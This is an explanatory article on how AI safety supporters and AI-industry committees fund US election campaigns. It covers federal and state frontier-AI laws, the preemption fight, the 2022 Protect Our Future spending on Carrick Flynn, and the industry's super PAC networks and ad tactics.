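# Electoral and campaign-finance strategies of AI safety supporters

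## What do AI safety supporters want from elections?

AI safety supporters are people and groups who want binding safeguards on advanced artificial intelligence, above all against large-scale harm. They most fear catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes mass death or that people permanently lose control of it. In the United States, some now fund and endorse candidates, buy advertising in primaries, rate legislators and gather signatures for ballot measures. Committees with money from AI investors and executives work against them, and by mid-2026 each side had spent at least $20 million, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026).

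The largest electoral organization on the safety side is Public First Action, a nonprofit with several affiliated political committees, led by Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave it $20 million, so the company is helping to pay for a campaign for rules that would bind it. Policy groups on the same side include Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The main opponent is Leading the Future, a network of political committees funded chiefly by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Molly White, an independent researcher and critic of the industry, says in WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) that the antagonism "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Her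 comparison is a fair warning about motives, but it doesn't settle whether the policies are good.

These policies are fairly modest, given that supporters fear mass death. Supporters want the developers of the most powerful models to publish plans for assessing and reducing the dangers, report serious incidents to the government, and let outsiders audit them. They also want Congress to leave state AI laws alone unless it replaces them with a strong national standard. The two camps differ most on this federal override of state law, known as preemption. Carson told CNBC that preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order" if it came with a comprehensive federal approach, and Leading the Future says it wants a national framework and does not oppose state laws as such. But the camps disagree about how strong the rules should be and whether states may go further than the federal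 government.

### The laws in California and New York

California enacted the first American statute written specifically for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect the following January. He had vetoed a stricter version, SB 1047, in 2024 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). SB 53 is mostly a disclosure law. Large developers must publish a safety framework and transparency reports, and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Employees who expose safety violations gain extra legal protection. Fines run up to $1 million, according to BillTrack50 (2025). Each company writes its own safety plan, and the main duties do not include an outside audit. The official bill analysis, the California Legislature's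 *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists Encode and the Secure AI Project among the organizations behind the bill, so safety groups had already won a state law before the 2026 campaign began. Newsom offered the law as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act similarly requires companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. Before signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul got lawmakers to weaken the reporting duties and cut the penalties, which brought the act closer to California's law. Leading the Future, an industry-funded committee, then supported the final law, CNBC reports, while spending about $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had pushed the stronger version and was running for Congress.

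### The fight over preemption

Opponents of state AI laws object to their cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for tech companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law, and warns that a company operating nationwide can't sensibly follow fifty different sets of rules. It also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that this figure rests on the association's own assumptions about how fast firms adopt AI, and that most of it is extra tax revenue. The argument about differing state rules is stronger than the savings estimate, because small firms do struggle with compliance costs, although the frontier AI laws apply to only a handful of very large developers.

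Congress has so far refused to act on the argument. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into their budget bill, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to take it out. That November, Republican lawmakers were again seeking support for similar language (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). On December 11, President Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from part of a federal broadband fund. A White House framework in March 2026 asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal rules already displace some state AI laws.

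None of these is a statute, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the view of Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, that neither the president nor the commission can erase a state law. Courts may well agree, but a threat can lead a state to weaken its law without a ruling. Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI act with a milder one in May 2026, before any judge had decided the suits that the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had brought against the 2024 act.

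The serious attempt at legislation came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In June 2026 they released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would have barred certain state AI laws for three years. Their op-ed, Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, praised the California, New York and Illinois efforts as serious work but argued that AI's risks "don't stop at state lines" and that only a bipartisan law would outlast a change of power. Carson called the draft a "generational mistake", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The House Democrats' own commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, and 203 state legislators from 42 states signed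 a letter against the proposed freeze on state laws.

On July 23 the pair introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It covers models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and its duties grow with the size of the company:

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | has trained, or begun training, such a model | transparency report with each new model; incident reports |
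| Large | revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | the above, plus a published safety framework and a yearly independent audit |
| Very large | revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending | the above, plus continuous assessment by a federally licensed outside body |

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million a day for violations. It counts certain kinds of incident as catastrophic if a single one causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which is a lower threshold than the word usually implies.

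On paper this gives safety supporters more than SB 53 does, but it has two drawbacks. First, outside assessors would judge whether a company's precautions are adequate, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines precautions as adequate once a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company with an optimistic view of the benefits would therefore have plenty of leeway. Second, section 9 would stop states from placing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws it targets. States would keep their general laws, their rules for businesses that use AI, and their protections for minors. Americans for Responsible Innovation titled its response *FRONTIER Act Improves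 on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

The November midterms changed the bargaining by giving Democrats both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. On November 19, Trahan published an outline of a rewritten bill with what she calls floor preemption, which would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. This is close to what safety supporters have been asking for, whereas a federal ceiling would stop states from requiring more than the national law does. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes.

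The bill is still far from becoming law. It expires with the old Congress in January and must be reintroduced. Fifty-six senators fall short of the sixty that most legislation needs, and the president who would have to sign it has spent a year trying to limit state AI rules. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that a Utah legislator, the tech association's chief executive and Butler disagreed about most things at a Washington panel on December 1, but none was confident that a comprehensive federal law would pass within a year. For now, no federal statute overrides the state frontier laws, and the newly elected Congress will decide whether one does.

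### Three ways an election can change policy

An election can put someone in office who will write an AI safety bill and spend political capital on it. Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, a Republican, wrote a state bill requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House told the majority leader that it was "categorically opposed". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary in June, by 69.5 percent to 30.5. He plans to bring the bill back as a senator.

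To produce policy, a champion of AI safety has to win and then persuade a majority who did not run on the issue. Winning is the easy part to measure. Fiefia's margin may have had little to do with AI, and the administration that objected to his bill is still in office. Success is less likely in Congress, where a new House member is one of 435. Before Bores's primary, White argued that Bores, as a "fairly junior congressperson," was unlikely to have much effect on AI legislation in the next few years. A few new members can still matter a great deal if they sit on the right committee or know more about AI than their colleagues.

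Election money can also influence sitting politicians who want to stay in office, by making them expect reward or punishment. The usual model is Fairshake, the crypto industry's committee, which spent about $200 million in 2024 on friendly candidates of both parties. A law on stablecoins, the digital tokens tied to the dollar, followed. Safety supporters have tried this on a smaller scale with Trahan. Roll Call reported in June that one of Carson's groups had run ads in Massachusetts pressing her over AI. Her June draft still contained the three-year freeze, but her November outline would let stricter state laws stand. The ads may have contributed to the change, but so may the objections of her own party's AI commission, the state legislators' letter and the new Democratic majority, any of which could have been enough.

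This route works only if legislators believe that the group can move votes in their districts, that it will be back in two years, and that its money depends on a particular vote rather than general friendliness. Even easy victories help build that belief. White expects whichever side wins to use its wins "as sort of a threat towards other candidates". A group that backs only sure winners can build the same reputation, but it won't last if someone looks closely at the races.

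Finally, campaigns can influence voters by raising an issue's salience, which is how much it weighs in a person's vote, as distinct from what the person thinks about it. Even if most Americans favor AI rules, politicians can ignore them for years without losing support. In an NBC exit poll in November 2026, more than half of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates, as Lau and colleagues report. Within weeks, members of both parties had formed a House caucus on AI safety and innovation with more than two dozen members.

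Public attention to AI leads to safety policy only if it lasts past election day and is tied to the right demand. The poll combined AI and data centers in one finding, but legislators could satisfy a voter angry about a nearby data center and the electricity bill that comes with it by passing a zoning law, without requiring audits of frontier models. Butler thinks voters increasingly see AI, surveillance and data centers as connected. If so, safety supporters gain allies, though those allies may have other priorities.

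### Committees, nonprofits and the limits on giving

Campaign-finance rules depend on who controls the money. A candidate controls their own campaign committee. In the 2025–26 cycle, one person could give it at most $7,000, half for the primary and half for the general election, and the committee had to report its larger donors publicly. People in politics call these capped donations hard money. An ordinary political action committee, or PAC, pools donations of up to $5,000 a year from each person and may give limited sums to candidates.

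A super PAC may raise and spend without limit, but it may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Its spending on ads and mailings that urge a vote for or against someone is called independent expenditure. It must disclose its donors, but a donor can be a nonprofit that keeps its own donors private. "Social welfare" nonprofits, or 501(c)(4)s, can lobby freely and do some election work, and generally need not name their donors. Critics call money whose original source stays hidden "dark money." Public First Action is a nonprofit that does not disclose its donors. The public knows about Anthropic's $20 million gift to it because the company announced the gift, and a spokesman says it may pay only for public education about AI policy, not for electoral politics.

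In 2010, the Supreme Court held in *Citizens United v. FEC* that the government may not cap what corporations and unions spend on independent political speech, reasoning that spending a candidate does not control cannot corrupt that candidate. Two months later, a federal appeals court applied this reasoning in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* and held that the government may not cap donations to groups that only do this kind of independent spending.

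Those rulings are one reason why nearly all the recorded election spending on AI is American. Britain and Canada, for instance, limit what outside groups may spend in a general election campaign, so a $20 million gift would have far fewer uses there. American primaries also let a modest number of voters choose the winner of a safe seat, which makes a single race worth spending on. Many of the leading developers are American companies, which Congress and the California and New York legislatures can regulate.

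## What happened when effective altruists first funded campaigns?

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how their money and careers can do the most good. Some focus on global poverty or farm animals, and others on preventing disasters such as pandemics and uncontrolled AI. Many AI safety groups grew out of this movement, but its first large election effort, in 2022, was about pandemics.

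### One donor and one favorite candidate

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and called himself an effective altruist, supplied nearly all of the money. He gave it through Protect Our Future, a committee that started in January 2022 to "help elect candidates who will be champions for pandemic prevention," in the words of its website. *Protect Our Future PAC* (2022), a FactCheck.org profile, reports that the committee's president had worked for Guarding Against Pandemics, an advocacy group that Bankman-Fried also helped finance. The committee raised $28.5 million, according to ProPublica's *Protect Our Future Pac*, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) traced at least $27 million of that to him. The committee first named its donor as Prime Trust, a Nevada company that was holding the money for him, and a spokesperson identified him only later, according to Protos'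 *Sam Bankman-Fried learns crypto donations don’t always win elections*.

Almost half of the committee's spending went into one race, the Democratic primary in Oregon's 6th district, a new seat with no incumbent. Its candidate, Carrick Flynn, had grown up poor in Oregon, gone to Yale Law School and helped found the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. He had never run for office. Congress had dropped a pandemic-prevention plan he had worked on from its infrastructure bill, and he told OPB (2022), Oregon's public broadcaster, that he wanted to go back and get that part right. The advertising put less emphasis on this. OPB described ads that presented him as a friend to seniors and a creator of jobs, so the race was a poor test of whether pandemic prevention wins votes.

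Protect Our Future spent $10.45 million supporting Flynn and $0.94 million opposing Andrea Salinas, a state legislator and his main rival, according to itemized filings in ProPublica's *Protect Our Future Pac Independent Expenditures*. An OpenSecrets researcher quoted by Protos said the total was several times the previous record for one group in a single House primary. In April, House Majority PAC, a committee close to Speaker Nancy Pelosi, added nearly $1 million for Flynn (Michigan Public, 2022). *National Democrats appear to be picking a favorite* (VanderHart, 2022) reports that six of the nine Democrats in the race then jointly denounced the party's national leaders for taking sides.

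On May 17 Salinas won 26,101 votes, or 36.8 percent, and Flynn came second with 13,052, or 18.4 percent, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon's 6th Congressional District election, 2022 (May 17 Democratic primary)*. *A Crypto Billionaire’s Campaign Spending Achieved Little in Oregon* (2022), from the Portland newspaper Willamette Week, calculated each candidate's cost per vote by dividing the combined spending of the campaign and its allied super PACs by the candidate's votes. The result was $1,217 for Flynn and about $101 for Salinas. Flynn's figure implies an early count of roughly 11,500 votes, and on the final count it falls to about $1,070. Critics have repeated the $1,217 figure ever since, but it is an average across all of Flynn's votes. Flynn would have won some votes without advertising, so the votes that the ads brought in must have cost more on average.

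### How the other endorsements fared

The committee did much better elsewhere. ProPublica lists 18 candidates it spent money to support, all Democrats. After the November election, 13 of them were in Congress or on their way there, according to Fox Business' *Here are the Dems who benefited from the left-wing PAC*. Excluding Flynn, that is 13 of 17, at an average of about $760,000 each.

That record is weak evidence of the committee's influence, because some of its candidates might have won anyway. Jesús "Chuy" García, a sitting congressman from Chicago, had no primary opponent, yet the committee reported spending $200,000 on him, according to The Block's *Win some, lose some* (2022). Shontel Brown of Ohio was also an incumbent and, The New Republic noted, chaired her county's Democratic Party. Willamette Week (2022) found in federal filings that every candidate the committee had funded by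 mid-May, except Flynn, had a legislative record.

Some of the races were competitive. The committee spent almost $2 million supporting Lucy McBath of Georgia, who beat Carolyn Bourdeaux, a fellow member of Congress, after redistricting led them to run for the same seat. In Illinois the committee endorsed Gil Villegas, who lost to Delia Ramirez. The money may have mattered in a few of these races, but a committee that mostly backs favorites will have a high win rate even if its ads have no effect.

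People were suspicious of Bankman-Fried's choices because he ran a crypto business and Congress was then considering how to regulate crypto. The committee's stated purpose was pandemic prevention, but its picks sometimes matched the crypto industry's. In one Chicago district it spent $500,000 on Jonathan Jackson, and Web3 Forward, a crypto committee, spent $491,000 on him. Web3 Forward had just received $500,000 from another committee whose donors included Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Their venture firm is now a chief funder of Leading the Future. Backing the same candidate doesn't prove a shared motive, but a legislator who benefits from a donor's money knows the donor's business, even if the donor talks only about pandemics.

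### Why Flynn lost

Within hours of the vote, Daniel Eth's *Some potential lessons from Carrick's Congressional bid* (2022) appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Eth, who had donated the maximum to Flynn, found the result encouraging because Flynn had come second of nine despite having few local connections, little practice at talking like a politician and a recent move back to the state. Eth argued that a candidate who prepared years ahead could avoid most of these weaknesses, and that Flynn would probably have won if he had held local office first. He also guessed that more than 30 percent of American effective altruists would have at least a one-in-five chance of reaching Congress if they committed themselves to a community and practiced, but one lost primary can't support that estimate.

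The replies from Oregon were less positive. A local Democratic district leader who co-chaired her county party's campaign committee wrote that Flynn had remained "an enigma to the voters" although three of his ads might run in a single hour of television. She had counted fewer than ten donations to him from Oregonians outside his family, compared with more than 750 to Salinas. She also wrote that voters want a representative who can handle many issues, and that Salinas had a record on health care, guns and the environment, while Flynn mostly offered assurances.

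The evidence that Flynn had weak local ties is strong, because much of it comes from public records. Salinas raised $349,000 inside Oregon and Flynn raised $20,200, according to Protos. Willamette Week (2022) reported in April that Flynn had voted in two of the 30 elections open to him since 2008. He never tried to meet the mayor of Salem, the district's largest city, and he angered environmentalists with remarks about protecting the spotted owl.

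It is harder to say whether the volume of advertising hurt Flynn. One volunteer recalled a poll in which 26 percent of voters viewed him unfavorably and only 7 percent viewed Salinas that way. The ads had made him known, but many of the people who now knew of him disliked him. Eth doubted that the amount was the problem, because rivals had also attacked other candidates backed by Bankman-Fried as tools of crypto, and those attacks mostly failed. He attributed this to the candidates' political experience. Other commenters thought that once one donor had spent over $10 million, the spending itself became the focus of attention. The 2022 races can't settle this, because Flynn had both the least experience of these candidates and by far the most money.

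In the last week of the race, the committee began attacking Salinas, the only opponent it spent money against in any race. An online version of the ad called her "a lobbyist for a corporation accused of driving up drug prices," and her campaign replied that she had never advocated for a drug company, according to Willamette Week's *Crypto Billionaire's Super PAC Goes Negative* (2022). A forum reader looked up the sources shown in one of the ads. The page cited for the claim that Salinas was a drug company lobbyist described her as a lobbyist for public employee unions. The closest thing to a drug company the reader could find was Express Scripts, a prescription benefits manager that was one of her 11 lobbying clients in 2014 and gave her campaign $250 in 2018. The reader concluded that the ad was very misleading, and the evidence supports this. But the ad probably did not decide the race.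 Filings date the first attack spending to May 11, six days before the deadline in a state that votes by mail, and Salinas won by two to one.

The commenters also disagreed about whether Flynn had been unlucky. The journalist Matthew Yglesias noted that BOLD PAC, the committee of Hispanic House Democrats, had spent over $1 million on Salinas, and he thought Flynn might have beaten a white state legislator who lacked that support. Another commenter replied that House Majority PAC began spending for Flynn on April 12 and BOLD PAC began spending on April 21, which suggests that BOLD PAC was responding to an attempt to push Salinas aside. Even then, outside groups had spent almost eight times as much for Flynn as for her. Large interventions provoke other groups to spend, so a donor who counts only the candidate's current opponents will underestimate the cost.

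Donors in this close-knit movement heard mostly from enthusiasts. One volunteer, who had given the maximum, admitted keeping quiet about the hostile press coverage and the lack of local donors for fear of hurting Flynn's chances. Another commenter doubted that such silence was common and thought nobody had taken the time to write a good case against donating. Eth himself noticed people citing even odds on a prediction market as proof of a close race, when the odds could just as easily have meant that nobody knew who was ahead.

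The local Democrat also thought the hundreds of donors from outside Oregon would have done more for pandemic policy by getting to know Salinas, since a new member has little power compared with a committee chair. One reader wasn't convinced that this would have achieved as much, and neither of them had data. Following her advice would at least have left the movement on good terms with Salinas, who won the seat.

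### After FTX collapsed

FTX failed in November 2022, days after the midterms, and the money became an embarrassment to the politicians who had taken it. Dozens of congressional candidates had received it directly or indirectly, according to Axios' *Bankman-Fried spent millions on Dem campaigns* (2022), and many had already spent it. *Politicians are regifting Sam Bankman-Fried's donations* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2022) describes how some gave their donations to charity to distance themselves from him. Bourdeaux, who had lost to McBath, told the Associated Press that super PAC spending on a politician's behalf is "not something they can refund."

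In December federal prosecutors charged Bankman-Fried with fraud and with conspiring to break campaign-finance law by exceeding donation limits and disguising the source of some of the money. People at FTX and its affiliates had given $71.5 million in the 2022 cycle, including at least $44.2 million to Democratic candidates and committees and at least $23.7 million to Republican ones, according to Roll Call (2022). Bankman-Fried later admitted he had probably given tens of millions more to Republicans as dark money, Fortune (2024) reported. Prosecutors dropped the campaign-finance count because of the terms of his extradition from the Bahamas, and in November 2023 a jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy. His colleague Nishad Singh, who had given Protect Our Future $1 million, pleaded guilty to charges that included making unlawful political donations.

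Eth also concluded from Oregon that ties to effective altruism do a candidate little harm. He had good reason to think so at the time. Flynn was a vegan who had spent years working abroad and had written about superintelligent AI with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, but his rivals ignored all of this and attacked the crypto money. Six months later the movement's best-known donor was facing prison, and effective altruism was well enough known that critics could attack it without first explaining what it was.

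The label stayed with the movement when it turned to AI. When OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days, many commentators blamed effective altruism, because two of the directors who had removed him had ties to it. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and crypto, accused Anthropic of frightening people to get regulation that suited the company. Opponents use "doomer" to mock forecasts of catastrophe, and "effective altruist" to suggest that a network of rich donors is behind the people who make them. The suggestion has some basis in Anthropic's case, since FTX had invested about $500 million in the company. That history is a fair reason to ask who pays for a campaign, but it doesn't help a voter decide whether developers should report serious incidents.

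The Block lists Alex Bores among the candidates Protect Our Future endorsed in June 2022, when he won his first primary for the New York Assembly. Four years later he was running for Congress, and Leading the Future was spending money against him.

By then safety supporters were backing Bores and Doug Fiefia of Utah, both sitting legislators who had worked on AI bills. Neither had Flynn's main weakness, though the Oregon race may not have influenced the choice.

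Funding practices have changed less. Anthropic announced its gift to Public First Action, which is better than concealing it behind a custodian, but the group's other donors can stay private. The group also depends heavily on one company with a direct interest in AI rules, so a scandal at Anthropic could embarrass its allies much as FTX's collapse embarrassed Democrats in 2022.

Small donors who give openly take a different risk, because anyone hiring for a government job can search federal donation records for their names. A researcher who hopes to advise an administration of the other party may reasonably decide that giving a candidate a few thousand dollars isn't worth that risk.

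## How does the AI industry spend money on elections?

The AI industry borrowed its election strategy from crypto. Fairshake, the crypto industry's committee, first built up a publicly disclosed bank balance. Fortune (2024) put it at $161 million in July 2024 and named the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz among the donors. Fairshake then attacked a few politicians who wanted tougher rules and paid for ads supporting many others in both parties. It spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat running for the Senate in California, and helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, according to Fortune (2025). The ads were usually about issues local voters already cared about, which seldom included crypto.

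The attacks also affected politicians whom Fairshake left alone. For a member of Congress who is undecided on a crypto bill, siding with the industry carries little political risk because few of her voters will notice, while opposing it might bring on millions of dollars in ads about crime or taxes. A budget of $100 million would fund ten attacks the size of the one against Porter, but far more than ten members have to wonder whether they will be targeted. Announcing a large sum therefore gives the committee some influence even in districts where it never spends a dollar. Ian Vandewalker, who studies money in politics at the Brennan Center for Justice, told The Texas Tribune that the AI industry's spending would probably have this effect, and that policymakers "may be afraid of making them angry by going against them."

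The threat is weaker if voters dislike the industry, because its attacks can then help the candidates it targets. In *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Weigel (2025) noted that only a small minority of Americans own crypto, whereas AI was already angering people in both parties. He wrote that the industry boosted the campaign of Alex Bores, a little-noticed candidate, by choosing him as its first target.

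Groups may also never spend the money they announce. In March 2026, Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit friendly to President Trump, claimed to have $100 million to promote his AI agenda. Almost three months later, Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* found no spending in federal or state records. The group insisted that reports about its budget were accurate. As a 501(c)(4), it doesn't have to disclose its finances until it files an annual tax return, so outsiders couldn't check.

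### Who pays for Leading the Future

Leading the Future, the AI industry's main committee, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in announced funding. Its founding backers, according to Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics*, were Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the AI search company Perplexity, and the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale. Conway's support was surprising because he is a major Democratic donor who had quit Fairshake a year earlier. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* (Moore 2025) describes his anger at Fairshake's $12 million ad purchase in the Ohio race. OpenAI says it is independent of Leading the Future, but its global policy chief helped conceive the group, according to the Los Angeles Times.

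Most of these backers gave the committee little or nothing. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, which draws on Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings, lists $25 million each from venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $12.5 million each from Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, and $100,000 from Perplexity, all by the end of March 2026. These contributions make up $75.1 million of the $75.5 million raised, so everyone else, including Conway and Lonsdale, gave at most about $440,000 combined.

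Leading the Future has announced much larger totals than it has reported to the FEC. In April 2026 it claimed that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. That figure, which legislators heard about, was nearly double what the filings showed. Some of the $65 million difference may have been pledges that donors had not yet paid. Another part probably went to the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors. The nonprofit later had about $50 million on hand, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*.

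The main committee mostly passes its money on to others, which keeps Democratic and Republican advertising separate:

| Organization | Legal form | Role | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | super PAC | collects donations and distributes them | $75.5 million raised by March 2026 |
| Think Big | super PAC | ads aimed at Democratic voters | $20 million from Leading the Future |
| American Mission | super PAC | ads aimed at Republican voters | $20 million from Leading the Future |
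| Build American AI | 501(c)(4) nonprofit | advertising on issues, now mainly data centers | about $50 million on hand |
| Building the Future | super PAC | ads in favor of data centers, from mid-October 2026 | $2.5 million spent |

The transfers grew as the primaries approached. In the first quarter of 2026, Think Big and American Mission each received $5 million, and a state-level committee called American Mission Florida received $3 million. In the second quarter, the two super PACs each received $10 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

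Separate committees let the same donors back a progressive in one state and a Trump loyalist in another without the two candidates appearing together. Still, the White House was unhappy that the industry was funding Democrats at all, according to an October 2025 NBC report cited by Transformer. Innovation Council Action was supposed to be the loyal alternative.

By July 2026, Citation Needed, Molly White's publication, had counted $9.3 million in spending by the network to support Republicans and $7.2 million to support Democrats. The network had spent another $8 million opposing Democrats, nearly all of it against Bores. It had spent nothing opposing Republicans, although some, including Doug Fiefia in Utah, have also written AI safety bills.

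### The network's case for one federal rule

Leading the Future mainly wants to elect members of both parties who will support a federal AI policy in place of separate state rules, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems* (2026). Josh Vlasto, one of its two leaders, told Axios its candidates would pass a "strong and smart national regulatory framework" that creates jobs, wins the race against China and protects children. His colleague Zac Moffatt, a Republican consultant, told Fox News the group wants a "deep bench" of members who understand the economic benefits of AI and the need for a clear national standard.

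The companies and their investors constantly cite competition with China in these statements. They argue that AI will decide which country is richer and stronger, and that complying with many different state laws would slow American developers but not Chinese ones. Collin McCune, Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, warned at the launch that bad policy could cause the country to lose its economic strength and national security. The China argument is stronger against broad state laws on how businesses may use AI than against frontier AI laws such as SB 53, which bind only a few very large developers.

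Leading the Future has said little publicly about what a national framework would require, so its endorsements are a better guide. In May it announced support for Representative Jay Obernolte in his California primary, calling the investment backing for "proven legislative champions." Weeks later, Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the draft that would have frozen certain state AI laws for three years. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had both supported the ten-year moratorium of 2025, which would have blocked state laws without putting federal safety rules in their place. Safety supporters therefore have good reason to doubt that the framework would be "strong." The group did eventually support New York's weakened RAISE Act, so it can accept some disclosure rules.

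### Ads about everything except AI

Ads from two networks of AI super PACs often don't mention AI, according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), a Bellingcat investigation of more than 300 online video ad campaigns from the midterms. In one network, Think Big praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, because he "fought back against MAGA," while American Mission, funded by the same donors, promoted Chris Gober of Texas as a "MAGA warrior." In the other, groups tied to Public First Action supported two Texas candidates, the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred, with ads that took opposite lines on Trump. None of these ads mentioned AI.

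Craig Murphy, a Republican consultant in Texas, said the group wanted to help candidates win instead of constantly bringing up its own issue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). American Mission had spent about $747,000 on Gober by late February, almost half of all advertising on his behalf in the primary, according to The Texas Tribune. The closest his ad came to mentioning AI was a line about technology investment in Texas to "defeat China."

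Voters who dislike AI have no reason to hold an ad that doesn't mention AI against the candidate, and the candidate still knows who paid for it. This suits a donor who wants access or gratitude. It is much less useful to anyone who wants to show that the public agrees with them, because a victory won on immigration or drug prices isn't evidence of what voters think about AI. That matters more for Public First Action, which says the public wants stronger rules and could use elections to prove it. The exception was the Bores race, in which both sides talked about AI.

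Committee names like American Mission and Jobs and Democracy PAC also make it hard for voters to learn who paid. Leading the Future has good reason not to advertise the connection. In a poll of more than 3,000 people in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters of likely voters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew the candidate had help from an AI super PAC. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that wants tougher AI rules, commissioned the poll, and people often overstate how much a single fact would change their vote. But the result is consistent with how both networks write their ads.

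### Thirty million dollars through two new companies

On May 5, 2026, the Campaign Legal Center, a nonpartisan watchdog group, complained to the FEC that the super PACs Think Big and American Mission were hiding whom they paid. Its summary, *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026), accuses them of using shell companies, which exist mainly on paper. Think Big had paid more than $6.4 million, 96.8 percent of its spending, to Lantern Production Consultants LLC, and American Mission had paid more than $4.1 million, 94.4 percent of its spending, to Summit Ridge Media Group LLC. Both companies were formed on the same day, a few weeks before the super PACs began buying ads. Both gave mail centers as their addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026).

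A super PAC has to report its payments and what they were for. The complaint argues that two brand-new companies could not have provided services ranging from buying airtime to producing ads, that they must have hired established firms, and that federal law required the super PACs to name those firms. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests a motive. Most political consultants work for only one party, and some may not want their usual clients to learn that they took money from a network that also helps the other side or opposes AI rules. The group has made similar accusations against two other political operations unrelated to AI.

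There is strong evidence that the companies are unusual, but the claim that they conceal other vendors is still an inference. Leading the Future told Wired that its tactics are legal, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by The Intercept. The FEC had too few commissioners to act on the complaint, and the payments continued. They had passed $30 million by late October, including $17.4 million to Summit Ridge. The summary's figure for Lantern, $21.3 million, may be a mistake because it exceeds the $20 million that Bellingcat traced from Leading the Future to Think Big and equals the two networks' combined spending on the Bores race.

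This arrangement hides vendors but not donors, so it keeps less from voters than the nonprofits on both sides do by keeping their donors secret. Voters who want to know who is trying to influence them learn more from a funder's name than from the name of the firm that edited the video.

### Meta and Google

Meta has concentrated on state politics. It put $45 million into a committee called the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million into a California committee. Its committees backed Democrats and Republicans, especially in states considering AI laws or pauses on data center construction, according to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*, which cites New York Times reporting. In California, Meta's group spent about $1.2 million to support Xavier Becerra, the Democratic nominee for governor. A Meta-backed committee spent a similar amount on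 state primaries in Texas, where Meta owns data centers and legislators plan to take up data center rules in 2027.

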